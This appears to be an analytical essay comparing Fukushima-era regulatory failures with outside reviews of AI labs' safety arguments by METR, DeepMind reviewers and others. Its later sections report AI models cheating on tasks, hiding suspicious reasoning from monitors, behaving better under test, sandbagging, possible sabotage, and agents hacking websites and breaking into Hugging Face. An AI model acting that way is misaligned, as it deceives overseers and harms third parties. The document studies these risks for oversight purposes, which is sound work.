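NISA's officials had little time to become experts, which left them badly placed to argue with an engineer who had spent twenty years on reactors. A private inquiry in 2012 complained that regulators changed posts every two or three years, and recommended training people who would spend their whole careers in safety regulation. The recommendation appears in *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, a review by the think tank Asia Pacific Initiative of what Japan had learned.

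NISA therefore used technical standards developed by others. It used a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to judge how high a tsunami a plant should withstand. NAIIC found that the society had chosen this method through an unclear process in which the power companies were improperly involved, and that NISA had accepted it without checking whether it was valid.

Regulators also left important precautions to the companies. In 1991 a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission decided that operators should plan for severe accidents using their own "technical competency" and "expertise", without detailed rules. The operators planned for problems inside the plant, such as human error, but not for earthquakes or tsunamis. Regulators told the companies that they needn't consider a total loss of power, then asked them to write a report explaining why they needn't. NAIIC got evidence of this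 only by using its legal right to demand it, after NISA failed to answer several requests.

NISA's legal powers were also limited. It could ask companies to check old reactors against new standards, but no law let it force them to make the necessary changes (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018, *Examining Regulatory Capture*). (Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor, had chaired NAIIC.) NISA asked for such checks when the earthquake guideline changed in 2006. TEPCO's final results were due in June 2009, but the company decided internally to postpone them until January 2016, and NISA accepted the delay.

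NAIIC blamed the capture partly on the regulators' lack of expertise, but it also said they shared the companies' fear of shutdowns and lawsuits because they had assured the public that nuclear plants were safe. That fear might have kept even better-trained officials from asking awkward questions.

### A wave of 15.7 metres

When the society published its method in February 2002, it assumed that no major tsunami-producing earthquake would occur off Fukushima. That July, seismologists at the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that a magnitude-8 earthquake of this kind could strike anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. They put the chance for any one part of that stretch at about 6% over 30 years.

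*TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) uses court testimony and company records to trace what TEPCO did with this forecast. Around December 2007, the civil engineers who assessed tsunamis for the company decided they had to use the forecast to comply with the 2006 guideline. The following spring, a contractor calculated that waves could reach 15.7 metres. The site stood 10 metres above sea level, and TEPCO had been preparing for waves of less than 6 metres. The engineers began to study breakwaters and a seawall.

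Their managers resisted. Kazuhiko Yamashita, second in command of the department, told prosecutors that protecting the plant against such a wave had seemed unrealistic to him. He admitted that he had no particular scientific grounds for rejecting it. His superior, Masao Yoshida, later called himself "almost an amateur" in the field. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast, and to keep the old design height until the society had finished. Makoto Takao, one of the engineers, testified that he "lost heart".

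TEPCO's managers overruled engineers who knew more about tsunamis than they did, whereas JPMorgan's traders and Bristol's surgeons had used technical claims to resist people who knew less. Hardwig's argument for deference implies that Muto should have believed his own specialists unless he had good reason to distrust them. He overruled them by sending the question to a learned society, which made his decision look like deference to experts.

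### How "more study is needed" worked as a defence

It was reasonable to ask for a study, because other specialists doubted the forecast, the seismologists who made it rated their confidence in it fairly low, and a company doesn't want to build a seawall of the wrong height. But TEPCO did nothing to protect the plant against a higher wave in the meantime, and its engineers didn't expect the study to justify keeping the old figure. One of them, Toshimichi Kaneto, testified that there was no technical material to overturn the forecast, so he assumed the company would have to build something eventually. Their manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw Muto's decision as "buying time".

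A rough calculation gives a sense of the risk of waiting. A 6% chance over 30 years is about 1 in 500 per year. If a sceptical manager had thought the seismologists had only a one in ten chance of being right, and that there was no danger if they were wrong, the annual chance of such an earthquake off Fukushima would still have been 1 in 5,000. That is four times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of the annual chance of a core melt from all causes at an American reactor. Not every such earthquake would have flooded the site, since 15.7 metres was the highest result. Even so, doubts about the forecast justified lowering the estimated risk but not treating it as zero.

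The study soon became a reason for further delay. In July 2009 Sakai asked a colleague who handled equipment to start planning protective measures. The colleague asked how he could take the problem to busy manufacturers before anyone had settled the wave height. Sakai had to agree, because his group could not do so until the society had finished its work. Okuyama describes this as an obstacle the company had created for itself.

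TEPCO also treated uncertainty differently depending on which conclusion it supported. According to NAIIC, the company used a biased probability calculation to argue that a large tsunami was unlikely. It then argued that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to base safety requirements on, and gave this as another reason to wait.

NISA knew enough to press the company harder. Since 2006 it had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, and that a wave higher than the society's estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the reactor core. It kept no records of its discussions about these risks and told the public nothing. TEPCO didn't give it the 15.7-metre result until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. NISA could have found out much earlier by asking how high a wave the government's own forecast implied, which an official could have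 asked without understanding seismology.

In those last weeks, seismologists were preparing a new edition of the forecast, and a NISA examiner warned TEPCO that the agency might have to issue instructions once it came out. On 3 March, according to Okuyama, TEPCO and other power companies met the officials who were drafting it. The draft mentioned huge tsunamis that had hit the coast repeatedly in the past, and TEPCO asked for different wording. By 8 March the officials had added that there was too little data to tell whether the earthquake behind one of them, in the ninth century, was part of a recurring pattern.

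### Was anyone held to account?

TEPCO investigated itself first and concluded in June 2012 that its staff could not have imagined such a tsunami. The company had appointed seven outside experts to verify the work. In its comparison of the four main inquiries, *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013) reports that the experts' chairman, Genki Yagawa, said they had "no authority". He had attended none of the interviews. After public criticism and a change of management, TEPCO admitted in 2013 that it had failed to prevent a preventable accident, but its lawyers continued to argue in court that its earlier precautions had been appropriate.

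Prosecutors twice declined to charge TEPCO's former executives. Japanese law lets a panel of citizens chosen by lot overrule such a decision, and a panel did so in 2015. Muto, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and a former vice president, Ichiro Takekuro, stood trial for negligence over the deaths of 44 people, mostly hospital patients who died after the evacuation. Prosecutors had learned about the July 2008 meeting by 2013, but the public heard the details only when the engineers testified at the trial. The citizens on the panel couldn't have judged the tsunami calculation themselves, but their decision led to a trial where the experts had to explain it in public.

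The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three men in 2019, finding that they could not have foreseen such a huge tsunami. A higher court agreed in 2023, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro. (Katsumata had died the year before.) In *Creating the “shape of this country”*, the concluding chapter of the think tank's review, Suzuki takes the 2019 ruling to mean that TEPCO broke no rule, because none required it to prepare for this tsunami. If he is right, the regulator's failure to set such a requirement helped the executives in court.

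Shareholders also sued former executives on TEPCO's behalf, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, then almost $100 billion. The judges considered the 2002 forecast credible enough to require action. They accepted that Muto could reasonably ask for a study, but not that he could leave the plant unprotected while he waited. Waterproofing the buildings, they found, would probably have prevented the worst of the accident. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the award, ruling that the forecast had not given the directors strong enough grounds to foresee the tsunami and order the reactors shut down.

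The judges who disagreed about the forecast were partly answering different questions. The 2022 court asked whether the forecast justified installing waterproof doors, while the courts that cleared the executives asked whether it justified shutting down a power station. As Rudner's argument about inductive risk implies, a forecast can be too weak to justify an expensive shutdown but strong enough to justify waterproof doors. The criminal court also needed stronger proof than a civil court would to find against anyone.

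Evacuees who sued the government lost in Japan's Supreme Court in June 2022. The majority held that a seawall designed for the tsunami predicted in 2008 would probably not have stopped the real one, which was larger and came from a different direction, so ordering TEPCO to build the wall would have made no difference. Waterproofing the plant might have made a difference, as a dissenting judge argued.

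TEPCO had to compensate the victims, with government support, and the state took control of the company. But after the 2025 rulings, no judgment against an individual had survived appeal.

### Blaming the culture

In his preface to the English edition of NAIIC's report, Kurokawa called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan". He traced it to habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority, and wrote that other Japanese people in those positions might well have done the same. Gerald Curtis, an American scholar of Japanese politics, replied in the *Financial Times* that blaming culture was "the ultimate cop-out", because it means nobody has to take responsibility. Yoichi Funabashi, the journalist who founded the think tank behind the ten-year review, was also not persuaded that culture was a main cause.

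Kurokawa looked beyond individuals because NAIIC thought that replacing a few people would change little if their successors worked under the same rules and incentives. That is a good argument, but it is about institutions and would apply in any country. Blaming a national character leaves nobody in particular to answer for the failure, even though politicians can reverse a decision to put the regulator inside the ministry that promotes nuclear power.

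Some of the evidence supports him. Sakai encouraged his engineers to take up smoking so that they could talk to senior colleagues in the smoking room. He also told Kaneto to win over about 80% of the departments involved before raising anything at a meeting. But the engineers argued for action in 2008 and 2009, so obedience doesn't explain why the company did nothing. Senior doctors at Bristol had kept quiet too. Asia Pacific Initiative reports that nuclear managers at a forum on safety culture in Sweden worried that their own compatriots were too quick to agree in meetings.

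Kurokawa and Ninomiya still argued in 2018 that a mindset shared by many Japanese people had to change, and that people should feel obliged to dissent. Dissent was not enough at TEPCO, because the engineers had no way to take their objections past Muto.

### A regulator that meets in public

In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. The new regulator is independent of the ministry that promotes nuclear power, makes its own rules, and can order a company to modify or shut down an old reactor that doesn't meet new standards. Its staff are not supposed to return to the ministries they came from. It also publishes minutes, and sometimes videos, of its meetings with companies.

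The new regulator has used its powers, although Kurokawa and Ninomiya called it a cosmetic change. When researchers found that an ancient volcanic eruption had produced more ash than anyone had assumed, the regulator ordered a new assessment of the danger at three plants that had already passed their reviews. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because the owner couldn't rule out an active fault beneath it. NISA, by contrast, had let TEPCO keep running its reactors while experts studied the tsunami risk.

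The open meetings have had a more mixed reception. Shunichi Tanaka, the authority's first chairman, wanted every discussion with the companies to be "fully open", so that the public would notice if they made odd requests. But companies dislike having their mistakes on record, and some feel unable to argue with the body that decides whether their reactors may restart. Suzuki concludes that they can hardly ask for a more efficient rule in public when so few people trust them. He thinks the regulator has become isolated, and that companies now do the "homework" it sets them without looking for other dangers.

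For example, a TEPCO executive told the reviewers that inspectors had insisted on chaining down emergency fire engines and power-supply trucks so that an earthquake couldn't topple them. In a real emergency, workers would lose time removing the chains. A frank conversation might have produced a better solution, though the executive's account doesn't show that having an audience prevented that conversation.

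The evidence that openness discourages frankness comes mostly from interviews in 2019 and 2020, some with people in the industry the authority regulates. Nobody compared what engineers said in public and in private, or measured whether safety suffered. The complaint is plausible, and it resembles Nguyen's worry about experts who have to justify themselves to non-experts. But the companies would benefit from private meetings whether or not it is true. A former senior NISA official, Eiji Hiraoka, told the reviewers that power companies still seemed to believe a regulator would give in if they lobbied hard enough.

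Suzuki would like the authority to copy Japan's financial regulator, which holds a continuing dialogue with banks about future risks. But JPMorgan's supervisors had that kind of access, and they believed much of what the bank told them. The authority could let engineers talk privately and publish a full record afterwards. This would let engineers think aloud, though it would not help those who fear the record itself.

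Public meetings also reveal little if officials make the decisions beforehand. Japanese newspapers reported that members of the authority had settled in private with its staff how to approach the volcanic ash before the public session. Suzuki writes that, if true, this undermines the authority's claims to openness and independence.

NAIIC wanted a permanent committee of the Diet, with independent expert advisers, to question the new regulator. Both houses set up committees on nuclear power, and in 2017 the lower house added an advisory board of seven, chaired by Kurokawa. But Asia Pacific Initiative judged that neither committee had the specialist knowledge to check the regulator's work. Tsuyoshi Shiina, a lawyer who had worked for NAIIC, told Asia Pacific Initiative's reviewers that the commission had wanted the Diet to have people with as much expertise as the officials they questioned.

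## Outside reviews of AI companies' safety arguments

AI companies, like TEPCO after Fukushima, have begun to let outside experts check their work. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, reviewed three of Anthropic's safety arguments between October 2025 and May 2026, and Anthropic let it see private material. In April 2026 another group reviewed an argument by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, using almost only public documents.

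### What METR could see and say

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it estimates the risks from its models and argues for its estimates. The first, a 2025 pilot, covered possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. A model that writes code for Anthropic might, for example, plant weaknesses for a later model to exploit, or secretly undermine safety research. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such sabotage leading to a catastrophe was very low.

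METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared with METR, including passages it withheld from the public, a critique by one of its own teams, and sample data from its tests. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not penalised the model during training for writing down suspicious thoughts. Models write out their reasoning as they work, and companies read it for signs of bad intentions, so a model that has learned to leave such thoughts out is harder to catch.

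Anthropic first answered that any training pressure of this kind was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company rechecked, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone with only the public version of the report could hardly have caught this mistake.

METR still had to take a lot on trust. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's official answers, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the company had scaled up training between models.

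Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. The company answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The two mainly disagreed about Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from these tests. METR was uncertain, because a model that recognises an artificial test may behave better than it would in real use. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own software tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

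Anthropic's private answers did not always reassure METR. The company told METR that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably made Opus 4.6 look more skilled than it was. METR then worried slightly less about the model's skill, but slightly more that other experiments in the report contained mistakes nobody had found.

METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It said it was more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

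The public cannot tell whether a redacted passage matters, so METR also judged Anthropic's redactions. In 2025 it found them reasonable. In March 2026 it read all five redacted passages and thought that publishing them would do Anthropic some harm and that the public would learn little about the risk, though the company could have released part of one with little harm to itself.

Anthropic also had power over METR's text. Under a nondisclosure agreement, it checked each review before publication and could remove sensitive information, although METR could say if this happened. In March METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic could also veto publication of either 2026 review. It never did, and METR was free to tell people that a review was under way, so they might have noticed if none appeared. METR wants to get rid of the veto, which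 gives a reviewer a reason to soften a review even if the company never threatens to block it.

METR's 2025 review clearly influenced Anthropic's report. During the review, the number of significant issues on METR's list fell from six to three and the number of minor ones from 17 to nine, mostly because Anthropic changed the report. METR had less chance to influence the company's actions. It began its official review of the Opus 4.6 report on 11 February 2026, the day after Anthropic published it.

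### A survey of sixteen employees

Later that month Anthropic published a broader risk report, and METR reviewed the section on automated research. The worry is that an AI system able to do researchers' work could speed up weapons or AI development too much for anyone to respond in time. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to measure the model's abilities, so it relied mainly on a survey of its staff.

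METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that 16 employees answered questions about the model. The key question was whether modest improvements to the model's tools could turn it into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. After contacting those five, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

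One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The accurate result was fifteen noes, four of them after a follow-up, and one missing answer. An outsider could have learned about the five original answers from another document Anthropic had published, but only the private correspondence showed that one answer was missing.

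### What fifteen noes can rule out

Suppose a share *r* of comparable employees would answer yes. If Anthropic picked *n* of them at random, the chance that all would say no is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *r* is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). For 15 answers, the rule gives 20%, close to the exact figure of 18%. So even if every no was sincere, nearly one in five of the company's researchers might have said yes. Anthropic would have needed about 300 noes in a row to lower that figure to 1%.

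The original answers look much less reassuring. Five of 16 people is 31%, and with so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be from 11% to 59%.

The survey's worst problem, which a larger sample would not have solved, was that its most sceptical answer covered too wide a range of beliefs. That answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen it, and so would one who thought it was one in a million. The result would have been the same if all fifteen employees had put the chance at 40%.

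That difference matters for a claim that the risk is very low. Suppose there was a 40% chance that the model could replace researchers, and a 1% chance that such a model would lead to a catastrophe. The risk would be 0.4%, which is four times the most that someone should accept if they think a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as a delay. The survey could not distinguish that risk from a negligible one. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

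The survey's wording also favoured a no. According to its introduction, people's answers would help in "ruling out" a dangerous level of capability, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up only with those whose answers implied a higher risk, so nobody would have found out if some of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But a company can bias a result without pressuring anyone, by double-checking only the unwelcome answers. JPMorgan's staff did something similar when they challenged the risk measures that gave warnings.

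METR found two gaps in the wider argument as well. Anthropic assumed that models would automate AI research before other fields, such as weapons research, and so treated it as an early warning for them. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically before automating it completely. If models ran every experiment and people only chose the direction, progress might still become dangerously fast.

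### Agreeing with the answer but not the argument

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating any dangerous field of research. The lack of reports is better evidence than a year without a catastrophe would be, because a model that could do researchers' jobs would be very valuable, and many of its users would have noticed that ability.

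Nobody can have this evidence before a release. METR said it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had to rely on the original report alone. A newspaper could accurately report that METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk and still mislead readers about how well Anthropic had justified its decision. Critics of emergency cooling in 1972 similarly complained more about the evidence than about the reactors.

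METR published two versions of the May review. In the second, METR assumed that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and make one smaller correction, so it left out those two complaints. METR (2026) recommends reading the first, which covers the report as Anthropic originally wrote it. This is a sensible rule for any reviewer whose comments lead to changes, because the final review alone would make the company's first attempt look better than it was.

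The review took 52 days from start to finished drafts. By then Anthropic had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm in this way:

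1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and where it is running.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a critic has to find something wrong with one of the premises or its wording. The argument also doesn't require showing that the model has no bad goals, which would be much harder.

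*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes how six people tried to assess DeepMind's argument. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had developed with the computer scientist John Rushby.

The method requires people to write out every claim in a safety case, the argument for it and the evidence behind that argument. Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a step. The company can answer a defeater by providing better evidence or narrowing the claim. It can also accept the remaining doubt, but only after working out how much risk this adds and telling the people who have to decide. Until it has done one of these things, nobody should rely on that step. The goal is an argument with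 no remaining credible doubts that could change its conclusion.

The six reviewers first read DeepMind's paper separately, so that they would not all focus on the same flaw. Later, two of them each took one branch of the argument, listed its defeaters (reasons it might fail), and criticised each other's lists. The group set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that the model is safe.

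### What counts as severe harm?

The reviewers struggled to assess the first claim because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had described such harm as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and said that society, not DeepMind, should decide what qualifies. A reviewer cannot check whether a model can cause severe harm without knowing what the term covers, so Barrett and colleagues chose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

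Barrett and colleagues then challenged the first premise. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are extremely good at hiding what they do, so an AI system under similar oversight would have to be equally good at it. Barrett and colleagues found little support for this beyond a short analogy with human employees, and they offered two counter-examples.

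In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, losing the firm over $460 million. In both cases, people with access to an important system made a change without needing any stealth, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

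Knight Capital is a weak example because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold. The losses from CrowdStrike's update were well above that threshold, but DeepMind could reply that a very expensive computer failure does not "significantly harm humanity". Whether the example defeats the premise depends on the definition DeepMind left out.

Both cases were also accidents, so they don't show that an employee who wanted to do this much damage could have planned it or done it twice. The CrowdStrike case still seems a good reason to doubt DeepMind's claim, because a deliberately harmful update might look just as routine as a careless one. DeepMind could answer by limiting the claim to much larger disasters, or by describing the controls that would stop such an update at Google.

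### How much do failed tests prove?

The second premise rests on tests in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly. Barrett and colleagues asked whether those results were more likely if the model lacked the dangerous abilities than if it had them. They gave no figures because they thought any would be too subjective, but hypothetical figures show why the question matters.

Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that a model lacks a dangerous skill, and models without the skill fail the tests 95% of the time. If models with the skill would fail only 10% of the time, a failure should make the reviewer about 97% sure. But if models with the skill would fail 60% of the time, perhaps because the tests are narrow or the models underperform on purpose, the same failure should raise the reviewer's confidence only to about 86%.

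The reviewers thought DeepMind's tests were moderately good evidence that the model could not reliably do the tasks tested, but weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use, where it might have tools and a longer memory. They also noted that DeepMind had reason to give its models more situational awareness, which makes a product more useful. A safety case that depends on a model lacking an ability needs to specify what would show that the case no longer holds, and DeepMind's did not.

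Some of the criticism may have been unfair to DeepMind. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They praised DeepMind for being unusually open about its reasoning and said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. Before the review, Mary Phuong of DeepMind had explained what the main claim was meant to cover. The reviewers later gave the company a chance to comment on a draft, but the main text of their paper records no reply. The public therefore cannot tell which of the reviewers' defeaters DeepMind could have answered.

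METR, by contrast, got answers and dropped some of its objections because of them. In March it stopped questioning one improvement in Opus 4.6's behaviour after Anthropic privately explained the cause. Others have not heard that explanation and have to trust METR's judgment that it was good.

### A reader without access

Outsiders can find a serious weakness using only public documents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the 186 pages that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company argued in part that its monitoring would probably catch a model behaving very badly. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic had unintentionally given its models open internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation. In three incidents, models hacked real websites, and Anthropic noticed only when similar trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

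He also doubted that the eight kinds of sabotage Anthropic had considered covered everything that might go wrong. The accident at Three Mile Island had exposed the same weakness in the hearing on emergency cooling. But he found several claims hard to evaluate as an outsider, especially those about how Anthropic trains its models. METR might have been able to check some of them.

Both kinds of reviewer start from questions the company has chosen. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead wrote its own assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

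### Who chooses the reviewers?

Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer. METR had the competence that effective challenge requires of a bank's critics, but it had no power over releases, and it needs companies' cooperation to get private material. Its reputation for candour gives it a reason to speak plainly, and the May review was unflattering. A less established reviewer might be more cautious.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, requires outside review of a risk report only when two conditions are both met. The first is that the report covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, calls this "a very high bar". The second is that the public version omits so much that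 a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusion, and people within Anthropic's governance decide whether it does. Otherwise, Anthropic says only that it will work towards regular outside review.

The rules for choosing reviewers are fairly strict. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the work and their superiors may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. Those people also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. The organisation's revenue, reputation and success should not depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar firms. The rules don't cover friends, former colleagues or people who hope to work at Anthropic, and excluding them might make it difficult to find reviewers in such a small field.

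Reviewers under this policy must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. This is a clear improvement on a veto. But they are asked to comment within 30 days, much less time than METR spent on a single section in May.

Anthropic admits that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for outside reviews of safety arguments. Even in the DeepMind review, some of the six reviewers had never worked on a safety case.

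### The Trust's unused power

Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic has needed approval from a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust for its choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026, list of policy changes). The Trust can also request an outside review of any risk report, even when the policy does not require one. Its members hold no equity in the company and are independent of its managers and investors, according to Anthropic's announcement (2026) that Ben Bernanke, the former Fed chairman, had joined the Trust.

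The Trust had not used this power when Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report. Mowshowitz wrote that if he were a trustee, he would request a review next time at the latest. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* put outside review first among the things that would settle the questions the report had raised.

The trustees may have had good reasons for not making this request, such as wanting to give the new arrangements time to settle. But they are well placed to make it, and they don't need to know how to test a model for scheming, just as Congressman Udall didn't need to understand fault trees. A request from the Trust would also carry more weight than one from a blogger, because Anthropic has committed to act on it.

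### How often do safety experts agree?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) provide some evidence that competent reviewers would not all reach the same verdict, so the choice of reviewer may matter. They built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. Such a researcher would agree with the test's answers an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

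Even that figure overstates how often experts agree, because the researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that people held with "strong" confidence. Experts who worked alone on harder comparisons would presumably agree less often.

If a company can approach three reviewers who judge independently, each with a 23% chance of departing from the usual verdict, the chance that at least one departs from it is 1 − 0.77³, or 54%. A company that wanted an unusual verdict could therefore get one more often than not by consulting all three before choosing one. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, and judging research proposals differs from judging safety cases. Still, this possibility is a good reason to have someone else approve the choice of reviewer, as the Trust now does, and to publish the name of every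 reviewer a company approaches.

Companies may use AI as an extra reviewer. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's argument about misaligned models. Claude and Mowshowitz both questioned whether Anthropic's tests could be trusted when the company knew in advance what it would measure. However, the best model in the TASTE study, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' answers on only 60% of the 92 pairs, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in 25. A model's review of the evidence for its own good intentions is also hard to trust, because a misaligned model could call weak evidence convincing.

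### Checking whether the decision-maker understands

When a model is too complex to test completely, reviewers can also examine the people who approve it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on each risk report. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to show that somebody understood the system, because nobody could have written it otherwise. That inference is less reliable now that AI can write a coherent document and companies are in a hurry.

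They propose that decision-makers should have to demonstrate the ability to explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to predict what would happen in new circumstances, challenge it, and revise it when the evidence changes. Decision-makers should also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. A member of parliament could ask for much of this without training in machine learning. If an executive can't name a test result that would have stopped a release, the member has learned something important about the decision.

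The proposal also covers the argument itself. Every safety case contains simplifications, so somebody has to check that each one is "true enough" for the decision at hand. One example is Anthropic's use of AI research as a stand-in for all dangerous research, which METR had asked the company to defend. If nobody can measure a risk directly, the argument may have to rest on theory, but reviewers can still ask what connects the theory to known facts.

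Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its robots. They devised tests for all five abilities, but nobody has taken them yet.

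## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it started from arguments Anthropic had written. For this inquiry, OpenAI let outsiders into its offices and showed them raw records of the agents' messages and reasoning.

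### Six days at OpenAI

The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They planned to spend two days on the premises at the end of July. In their first private report to OpenAI, they asked questions about how the company had put the data together, so OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they complained that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI had them back for two more days and gave them a fuller set.

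The extra visits were worthwhile. Until the third one, the investigators thought that an agent's name, which kept appearing in the logs, referred to a phase of a project.

They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. To read every transcript in six days, each of the three would have had to read about 72 a day. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable", and warned that their data was missing a small fraction of the relevant activity.

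OpenAI did not pay for the inquiry, but it gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty quotations in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others. Readers can't see what OpenAI removed, but METR, which has seen it, states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

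### What the investigators could not ask

OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in at OpenAI itself, the company's own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat.

Those limits left out much of what people at OpenAI had done. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts the findings of a scientific panel set up by the United Nations. The panel found that OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Under those limits, the investigators could explain what the agents did, but could not determine whether OpenAI's staff had missed a chance to stop them.

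In OpenAI's defence, three people could hardly have covered all of this in six days, and the company was still investigating. It also voluntarily brought the team in early and answered their questions.

But the voluntary arrangement affected the report. METR admits its team knew that publishing an inquiry might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. This concern influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would not have had to worry about being invited back.

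### Three dismissals

About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed three of its own safety researchers. OpenAI first said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. OpenAI defended the dismissals and accused the researchers of a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

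EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the central disagreement. OpenAI said on 9 October that an internal investigation had found breaches of its rules. The researchers said that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs.

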